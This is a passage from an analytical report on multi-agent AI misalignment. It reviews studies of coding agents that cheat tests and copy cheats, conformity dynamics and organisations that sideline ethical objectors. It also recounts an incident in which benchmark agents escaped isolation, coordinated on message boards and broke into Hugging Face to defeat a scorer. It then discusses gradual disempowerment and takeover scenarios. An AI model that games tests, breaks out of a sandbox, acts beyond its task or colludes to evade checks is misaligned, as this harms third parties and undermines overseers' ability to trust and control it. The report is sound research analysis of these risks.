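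One of the best-known results is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Nearly the same share of team agents, 33%, cheated in the first round, when they had nothing to copy. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, so the rejected cheats could have had some influence. We cannot tell how much without a comparison group that faced the same reviewer and an empty record.

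Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. No code carried a label and nobody had approved any of it, so approval was not necessary for cheating to spread. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule, so the planted cheater was not always enough to make cheating spread.

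Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. A group that aimed to beat the tests should have been better at passing on its methods, which suggests that these groups did not have that aim.

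The agents' messages support the same conclusion. When the cheater recommended its approach in the team chat, cheating did not increase. A warning from an honest agent reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents then cheated anyway. If anything in these teams was correcting departures from a goal, it was the honest agents, and the goal was to follow the rule.

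In Vaid's experiments, the experimenter usually introduced the first cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to produce agents that cheat, put them to work with agents that had not had this training, and found that the strategy could spread. Reinforcement could therefore create a habit that then passes by copying to agents whose own training never rewarded it. The two studies differ on which models are most at risk. According to Vaid, the other study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The researchers in that study caution that an agent may also fail to copy a cheat because it cannot make it work.

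### Majorities that maintain themselves

A loop can also run when agents have no success to copy. In the simulations in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, agents choose between two opinions after seeing what the others support. The prompt mentions no reward and the agents remember nothing, so they cannot be adopting an opinion because it helped anyone.

The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and found that one formula described almost all of the choices:

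P = ½ × {1 + tanh[β × (m + h)]}

- P is the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion, A, over the second, B.
- m is the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B. It runs from −1 to 1.
- h is the model's bias towards A. It is negative if the model leans towards B.
- β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At 0, they choose at random.
- tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1.

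Suppose that β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A with probability ½ × (1 + tanh 0.2), or 60%. If the group instead starts with 95% of agents supporting B, m is −0.9 and the probability of choosing A is only 4%. Because this is less than the 5% who already support A, support for A falls slightly, and the group settles with about 96% of agents supporting B, even though the model is slightly biased towards A.

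With a stronger bias, the result changes. If h is 0.4, an agent in the same group chooses A 12% of the time. This is more than 5%, so A gains support, each gain makes the next more likely, and eventually most of the group switches. When β is greater than 1, the dividing line between the two outcomes is:

h = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × arctanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, this gives 0.707 − 0.441 = 0.266. A group can get stuck on the disfavoured opinion if the bias is smaller than 0.266, but will escape if it is larger.

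The study's phase diagram plots each pair of opinions by its β and h and draws this line between the regions. The region where groups can get stuck contained more than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini model and about 30% for a small GPT model. The researchers then started groups of each model on the disfavoured side. As the line predicted, the groups stayed there for pairs in that region and recovered for the others.

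Temporary pressure can have the same result. The researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50, then removed them once the group had switched. On gender self-identification and biological sex classification, the group kept its new opinion. On renewable energy and fossil fuels, it returned to its old one, even after 225 such agents had pushed the other way.

Widespread support for B sustains itself through a feedback loop, because it makes each agent more likely to choose B. But A would sustain itself in the same way if it had the majority. Agents respond only to how many others hold an opinion, so any good or harm the opinion does is a by-product. Hayek's path in the wood persists for a similar reason.

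If a few agents switch to A, the majority soon influences them to switch back. The majority opinion persists, but only in the way that a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a nudge. If the researchers hid the other agents' opinions, nothing in the group would look for another way to learn the majority opinion.

The study measures misalignment against the group's own behaviour from an even start, so even harmless choices can count as misaligned. Its pairs include cats and dogs, and pizza and pasta. A group that would naturally settle on pizza but got stuck on pasta would count as misaligned, though an operator might prefer pasta. The study describes the agents as individually aligned, but it estimates each model's bias from its answers inside a group.

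### Organisations that leave out their objectors

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that we should judge alignment by a target chosen in advance, because people can afterwards describe almost any bad outcome as unintended. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's published constitution as such a target. They mainly studied Claude models, which Anthropic trains to follow the constitution, and counted departures from it as misalignment. They gave the same tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents that all ran on the same model.

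In ten of the 12 tasks, a consultancy had to write a business plan. The researchers based these tasks on actions by American regulators against companies, such as one over discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were software projects. In one, the agents had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract the most views, and the researchers had made false stories more popular than true ones. In the other, they had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending one home.

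With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. The ethics gap arose partly because single agents refused tasks more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, the gap in the consultancy tasks fell only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. People who rated a sample of the plans without knowing which system had produced them also found the organisations' plans less ethical.

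The researchers looked through the transcripts for reasons. Managers divided each task into pieces, and an ethical constraint tended to disappear if nobody wrote it into a piece. Agents searching the web or projecting revenue rarely asked whether the whole plan was acceptable. Some agents with broader roles raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored the concerns and then left those agents off later emails. In the software team, agents often approved one another's work without checking it for conflicts with their own.

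Leaving objectors off emails is the part that most resembles selection. Agents that objected to the plan received fewer messages, while contributors kept receiving them, so the final plan came mostly from the contributors. What this selection was for is less clear. The other agents may have wanted to avoid ethical objections, or they may have stopped writing to any agent that did not send usable work. An experimenter could test this by having some agents delay the plan with complaints about its formatting. If their colleagues dropped them just as quickly, the loss of ethical advice would be a by-product.

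Each organisation started its task afresh, so one unethical plan could not make the next more likely, and the harm could not sustain itself over a longer period. The comparison shows that organising these agents made their work worse by the constitution's standard, and the transcripts suggest how. It gives no reason to say that the organisations aimed at unethical plans. Such plans were often a good way to reach their assigned business goal.

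The size of the problem also varied with the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, organisations scored lower on ethics than single agents by these amounts:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy plans | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The gap almost disappeared with the newer model in two settings but did not change in the third. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with GPT models, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone. The experiments support the view that individually aligned agents can form a misaligned group, but they also show that better individual training sometimes nearly solves the problem.

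Firms could supply the missing feedback loop by keeping whichever AI organisations produce the most profitable plans. If the plans are profitable partly because they are unethical, then the unethical plans will help to keep those organisations in use. Researchers could test this with a version of the news task in which true stories are as popular as false ones. They would let operators choose between systems by number of views and check whether the operators still ended up with the systems that recommend the most misinformation.

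### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark, which they were supposed to work on in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

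These agents behaved much more like a group with an aim than the purchasing agents did. They spent days looking for ways to make the automated scorer pass them, and pursued several approaches at once. When the agent in charge of a shared file stopped answering, another announced that it would take over, waited for objections, and then did. One agent wanted to email a stranger for access to some data, asked the others for consent, and dropped the idea after a veto. Pettit looks for the ability to make and keep commitments, and this group had it to some degree, though agents also ignored agreements and interfered with one another's work.

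Much of this may have happened simply because the agents had the same problem. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the required way. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating, and a method that got past the scorer for one agent would probably work for the rest. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the hardest 22%.

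The agents' stated reasons fit this explanation. METR examined 100 agents that joined the break-in during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were interested in the scorer, and 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. An agent could have several motives, but for about 60 the main one was to understand or reach the scorer. Each of these agents had its own reason to join, just as each of 200 purchasing agents in a hurry would have a reason to avoid a slow manager.

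These figures are approximate. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, and they did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail. The model that did the reading, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but could not rule it out.

There is another reason to prefer an intentional explanation. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to get the correct answer to any of their tasks. They did not simply submit it, because they expected the scorer to read a record of their actions and fail them for cheating. They broke into another company largely to learn how to get past this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not using. The effect they anticipated explains the break-in even though there was no actual effect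 on the scorer, as with the older child whose tantrum fails.

### Helping the group

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to learn something that would help the others, so self-interest does not explain everything the agents did. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated to end its run for such an experiment, then concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

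This agent believed that the scorer would fail it anyway, because it had already seen the answer by a forbidden route, so its choice does not show that the group's interest had overridden its own. Recruiters looked for volunteers who had little left to lose. Another agent, which had proposed one of these experiments, cancelled its own version when it decided that the risk to its task was too great. Even when an agent does want to help its peers, that is an aim of the individual agent. One researcher noted that the agents' training had sometimes involved collaboration, which may explain their willingness to help.

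No single agent seems to have been behind the whole effort either. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and 9 of 30 sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. But it did not lead the break-in, and apparently lost interest once the others found nothing there that served its plans. Early on July 12, all 11 of the most important coordinators of the break-in stopped running, and activity fell sharply. A large share of the other agents stopped at the same time, however, so the drop is not a useful test of how much the group depended on those coordinators.

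The agents therefore shared an aim, as a team of burglars does. They discussed it openly, divided the work and adjusted their plans to achieve it. Shared individual aims and a willingness to help are enough to explain this. Elster's objection to purposes without purposive actors does not apply, because there were hundreds of such actors.

Feedback may still have affected how many agents joined the break-in. After one agent announced that it had gained some access to Hugging Face's files, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. Early success seems to have attracted more attempts, which led to more success. On Ylikoski's definitions, the explanation would then be both intentional and functional, since agents saw what earlier actions had achieved and acted on it. Imitation could also have contributed. One agent acknowledged that the break-in was outside its task's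 scope, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Separating these influences would require showing similar agents the same board with the successes changed to failures, much as Vaid changed the labels on cheats.

Copying is easier to see in a more innocent habit, the use of personal mailboxes on the board. One agent set up a mailbox that nobody used. Some hours later another agent, apparently without knowing about the first, set up its own because the main list had become too long. Others then began using mailboxes, and one noted that its own mailbox's list would probably be shorter. Mailboxes seem to have spread partly because they worked, and the agents that copied them could say why.

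A function that no agent recorded in its reasoning would most likely come from the agents' training. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. If so, reinforcement may have given the model a general tendency to do this, and the tendency's selected effect would be higher scores. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also warns that persistence, though valuable, can amplify misalignment. But every copy of the model would have had the tendency to exploit its environment before the copies interacted, so the tendency would help explain why so many agents were ready to cheat without giving the group a function of its own.

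Cooperation in cheating could have spread during training because it benefited groups of agents. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If agents that read those boards scored higher, reinforcement would have favoured using them, and perhaps also posting, provided that the agents that posted shared in the gains. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could investigate this by comparing the scores of agents that used the boards with those of agents that did the same tasks without them, and then testing whether later versions of the model were quicker to cooperate.

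## Whether a warning about AI collectives needs a known mechanism

OpenAI could skip all of these comparisons and still decide that its agents must not break into other companies. Similarly, if the purchasing agents spent $400,000 without review in July, $500,000 in August and $600,000 in September, their manager can warn the firm to expect about $700,000 of unreviewed spending in October, even if he is wrong about why they split orders.

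Elster's objection applies to explanations, so it does not directly affect this warning. The manager says that harm is likely unless somebody acts, which is different from saying that escaping review keeps the splitting going. But his forecast assumes that whatever raised the total each month will keep raising it. If the agents are copying one another, for example, the increase should slow once nearly all of them split their orders.

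### Acting on a forecast

Doctors often have to act before they understand a disease. Hill (1965) writes in *The environment and disease* that the decisive question for preventive medicine is whether changing something in people's environment changes how often they fall ill. How it does so "may call for a great deal of research". Rosner (2015) quotes Hill as saying that incomplete science does not free us to postpone "the action that it appears to demand". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* similarly warns that waiting for a solution to alignment could delay measures that people already need.

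Hill's question is easier to answer than Elster's, but answering it takes more than a correlation. The firm can answer it by rerunning its agents under a different rule, which nobody can do with a national economy.

A warning does not need to mention an AI system's aims either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control when AI systems disrupt their activities, even if no AI system gains control. The manager has therefore lost some control over the firm's spending, whether or not any agent, or the group as a whole, aimed to take it from him.

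Some decision rules do not require a probability. Elster (1979), in *Risk, uncertainty and nuclear power*, compared nuclear power with fossil fuels using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone could argue in the same way that a permanent loss of human influence is so bad that we should avoid any risk of it. But to apply maximin, we need to know which outcomes are possible, and it is often a mechanism that persuades us an outcome is possible.

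### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, warn that people could permanently lose influence over their economies, states and cultures without any AI system planning it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These institutions serve people partly because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation.
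2. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at most kinds of work.
3. Companies and governments that keep relying on people fall behind those that replace them.
4. Institutions that no longer depend on people have less reason to serve them.
5. Losing influence over one institution makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. People eventually lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens.

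Kulveit and colleagues name four mechanisms that would lead companies to replace people. A company that waits for human approval loses out to rivals that act at once. A company can copy an AI system cheaply, whereas a person needs years of training. Employers have to follow labour laws and pay social security contributions for people, but few comparable rules apply to AI. People who expect AI to take over a job may also stop training for it, which makes their replacement more likely. Governments have further reasons to replace people, including rivalry with other states and the prospect of officials who never disobey.

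Competition is the kind of mechanism Elster accepts, so the third step is fairly well supported if the second is true. The fourth step is less secure. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes and can therefore give less attention to their citizens. Such states still need people to staff their police and ministries, so they are only a partial test. Norway, which also has a great deal of oil money, has remained a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to judge how much institutions' dependence on people matters, because nobody has seen a society without it.

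The fifth step determines what kind of explanation this is. When a company replaces its workers to save money, the workers' loss of influence is at first a by-product. It becomes a harmful function if it leaves people less able to resist the next round of replacements, because it then helps keep the process going. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes. This example shows that economic power can buy political influence, but not that it would usually overcome resistance.

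In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse. He expects people to resist, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and he expects the European Union, the United States and China to take different paths. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, but they expect AI-powered surveillance and policing to make it less effective, which is another link they assume.

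Jedlička's alternative is no easier to test. He thinks resistance could halt AI development, people could ignore the warnings, or a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He does not specify when to expect each result, and he presents these mechanisms as a way to widen the range of futures people consider. They give good reason to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly, but not to think it would fail.

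Other writers have tried to spell out the steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the economic part of the scenario into a flowchart. AI becomes capable, companies use it widely, and people lose their jobs and can no longer afford what they need to survive. The flowchart makes the last step easy to question, since governments could support people who have no work. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a different main mechanism, in which AI systems allocate resources to whatever is most conspicuous and slow human deliberation comes to look like a drawback. If that is right, easing competition between companies might not help much.

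One of Kulveit and colleagues' examples comes close to an observed feedback loop. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as an emotionally volatile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, can take on the role after a few lines of prompting. But models can also imitate other characters, such as Hamlet, on request, so this ability doesn't show that publicity helped Sydney spread. Showing that would require comparing similar models trained with and without the articles about Sydney.

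### Processes that persist whoever carries them out

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

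Critch's main example is a set of stories about a "production web". In the first, companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and companies without it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and regulators cannot keep up. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. The second and third versions end the same way. In the second, software replaces the engineers first. In the third, some banks automate to keep up with the companies, whereas in the first version the companies stopped using banks.

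He names competitive pressure to produce as the mechanism, and calls it a control loop because it favours faster methods and eliminates slower ones, including people. He thinks someone who identifies this loop can predict that machines will replace people, even without knowing whose job will go first. He does not recommend treating the process as an agent. His collaborator Thomas Krendl Gilbert, posting as tkgilbert, adds that the explanation lies more in roles and market structure than in what particular firms do.

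The three stories illustrate what a robust process would look like, but they are not evidence that this one is robust, because Critch chose how they end. The restaurant example may also mislead. Each walker wants lunch, so one who wanders off comes back, whereas a company that falls behind closes and its rivals take its customers. The walkers would change course at once if they found out the restaurant was shut, but companies might go on competing even if all their owners knew that it would end badly.

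The argument also has a gap: competition can explain why companies produce as much as possible, but not why their owners would lose control of the proceeds. One possible explanation is that each board lets its software act with fewer checks because rival boards have done the same. Researchers could look for this now by comparing how many decisions people still review in industries with more and less competition.

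### Why the cause matters for the remedy

A warning without a mechanism can be as hard to refute as the Marxist account of taxes that Elster criticised. Warnings are also difficult to assess because people may act on them. If governments respond to Kulveit and colleagues' warning and people keep their influence, the warning may have been right and useful, or there may never have been any danger.

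Kulveit and colleagues could make their warning easier to test by predicting the intermediate changes they expect. They suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. But they concede that we often lack an outside reference point for judging how well an institution serves people. If managers start making half as many decisions, they may have lost influence, or they may have delegated routine decisions and kept the ones they care about. Someone would have to specify in advance which results would count against the warning.

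The cause also determines which remedy will work. Four of the possible explanations of order-splitting call for different ones:

| Why the agents split orders | What the firm should do | How the remedy could fail if the cause is different |
|---|---|---|
| Their shared model has a habit of placing small orders | Retrain or replace the model | If agents copy old orders from the record, the new model may learn to split orders within weeks |
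| They copy fast orders, and suppliers ship small orders sooner | Change what they copy, for example by ranking past orders by price | An agent with a built-in habit splits orders without looking at the record |
| Their instructions tell them to be quick | Reword the instructions | Agents may keep copying the old format whatever their instructions say |
| One agent wants to avoid the manager and supplies the templates | Find that agent and replace it | If no such agent exists, the firm may replace dozens and see no change |

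The firm does not always need to know the cause before it acts. Suppose unreviewed orders will lose it $200,000 over the next year. Retraining the model costs $60,000 and would prevent 90% of the loss if the cause is a shared habit, but none of it otherwise. Adding up the pieces of each order costs $20,000 and would prevent 80% of the loss, or only 20% if something among the agents looks for a way round the rule. The auditor thinks there is a 25% chance of a shared habit and a 10% chance that something would look for a way round. The expected savings, before costs, are:

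- Retraining: 0.25 × 0.9 × $200,000 = $45,000
- Adding up the pieces: (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) × $200,000 = $148,000

Retraining now would cost more than it could be expected to save. If the auditor first tested an agent on its own and found the habit, the expected saving from retraining would rise to $180,000. Adding up the pieces is worth doing now, because it would save $40,000, twice its cost, even if she were certain that the agents would look for a way around it.

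Few society-wide remedies are this robust. Kulveit and colleagues consider taxing AI profits and giving the money to people who have lost their jobs. That would help if the main problem were lost income. But if governments serve their citizens because they depend on citizens' taxes, the policy could make things worse by leaving citizens dependent on the government instead.

Knowing how the feedback loop works can also keep people from adopting an obvious remedy that would not work. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* recounts a study of software that decides where to send police. Officers observe more crime wherever the software sends them, and their reports lead it to send more officers to the same places. This can happen even if the reports are accurate for the areas officers visit, so better record-keeping would not solve the problem.

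### Judging a collective by its outcomes

Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, so they can call an economy misaligned without saying that it wants anything. By this definition, the purchasing agents become less aligned as more spending goes without the review that the firm wants, whatever the cause.

*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment by both objectives and outcomes. An agent is aligned in a society if its objectives fit with those of other agents on a task, it respects the variety of users' values and preferences, and it ensures humanity's well-being. In the paper's example, AI agents represent a charity, two governments and a delivery company after an earthquake. All of them want aid to arrive, but the charity wants to help whoever needs it most, each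 government favours its own citizens, and the company wants to control costs. If the agents agreed on a plan that worked smoothly but neglected the people in greatest need, they would be misaligned even though none of them aimed at neglect.

The parts of this definition can conflict. Sellers that collude to keep prices high have compatible objectives, but customers are better off when sellers with conflicting objectives undercut one another. Carichon and colleagues list collusion as a danger, so they presumably think harm to customers matters more than compatibility among the sellers. They take other dangers, such as groupthink, from research on people. They also call for simulations and measures to detect misalignment in groups of agents. Until somebody runs such tests, the comparison with people suggests what to look for but does not show that AI groups behave the same way.

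Judging by outcomes has two advantages. An auditor can add up unreviewed orders without deciding what 200 agents want. The definition also covers harmful by-products and harmful functions, so a developer cannot dismiss the damage by pointing out that no agent intended it.

However, whether the agents count as aligned can depend on when somebody checks. Suppose that in March they save the firm money by choosing a supplier with good references, but in June the supplier goes bankrupt and keeps the firm's deposits. Judged by outcomes alone, the agents were aligned in March and misaligned in June, although they had not changed. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* compares this with negligence law, which judges people by what they could have known when they acted.

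What people want can also change because of what the agents do. After a year without orders to review, the manager may decide he prefers it that way, and the agents would then count as aligned without having changed their behavior. A definition based on aims has the same weakness if it refers to what people would accept. This is another reason to fix the target in advance.

Good outcomes can also mislead. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that when agents share a weakness, their shared mistake can look like genuine agreement. If three copies of one model check a supplier and all miss the same forged certificate, no one will notice a problem until the goods fail to arrive.

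The main cost of ignoring aims is that the firm cannot judge from the unreviewed total whether to expect workarounds.

### How much evidence each action needs

The following standards are this report's own proposal. They depend on the harm an action would do if the suspicion behind it were wrong, and on the assumptions about the cause that the action relies on.

| Action | Evidence needed | How much of the mechanism must be known | Example |
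|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A worsening trend, or a plausible path from the agents' interactions to harm | None, but somebody must say in advance what to measure | Count the large purchases that no human reviewed |
| Changing incentives | A comparison, rerun or small trial in which the change reduces the harm | Only enough to choose the change and notice side effects | Approve orders faster, or stop ranking them by speed |
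| Suspending a system | Serious harm that is happening or likely soon, and reason to think that milder measures would be too slow | None for a short suspension; for a long one, enough to expect the harm to return after a restart | Stop all purchases for a day while the firm checks its accounts |
| Asserting a misaligned aim | Behaviour that corrects departures from the end and finds new routes to it, in tests that rule out the rival explanations | Enough to say whose aim it is | Agents accept a week's delay to avoid a manager who approves orders at once |

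Whether to suspend a system depends mostly on how bad the harm is, while whether to say it has an aim depends on what produces its behaviour. Either step can therefore be justified without the other. OpenAI would have been right to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face even before anyone had read their reasons. A firm might have excellent evidence that its agents are trying to escape review but no need to shut them down if they never succeed.

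Asserting an aim needs at least as much evidence as suspending a system, because other people will act on the assertion. They may stop using the same model elsewhere, or spend months looking for a plan that does not exist. The manager can say much sooner that the agents *might* be trying to avoid him, as long as he also says what would change his mind.

By these standards, Kulveit and colleagues have given ample reason to monitor how much influence people keep. The strength of the case for changing incentives depends on the proposal, and governments could often try a policy in one industry first. A long halt to automation across the economy would need much better evidence for the fourth and fifth steps of the argument. Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Critch claims that the economy aims to disempower people.

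If the loss of influence would be permanent, however, complete evidence might arrive too late to be useful. This is a good reason to restrict or suspend systems on weaker evidence than we would otherwise want. But the standard of evidence for saying that a collective has an aim should stay the same, because the severity of a harm does not make it more likely that anything is aiming at it.
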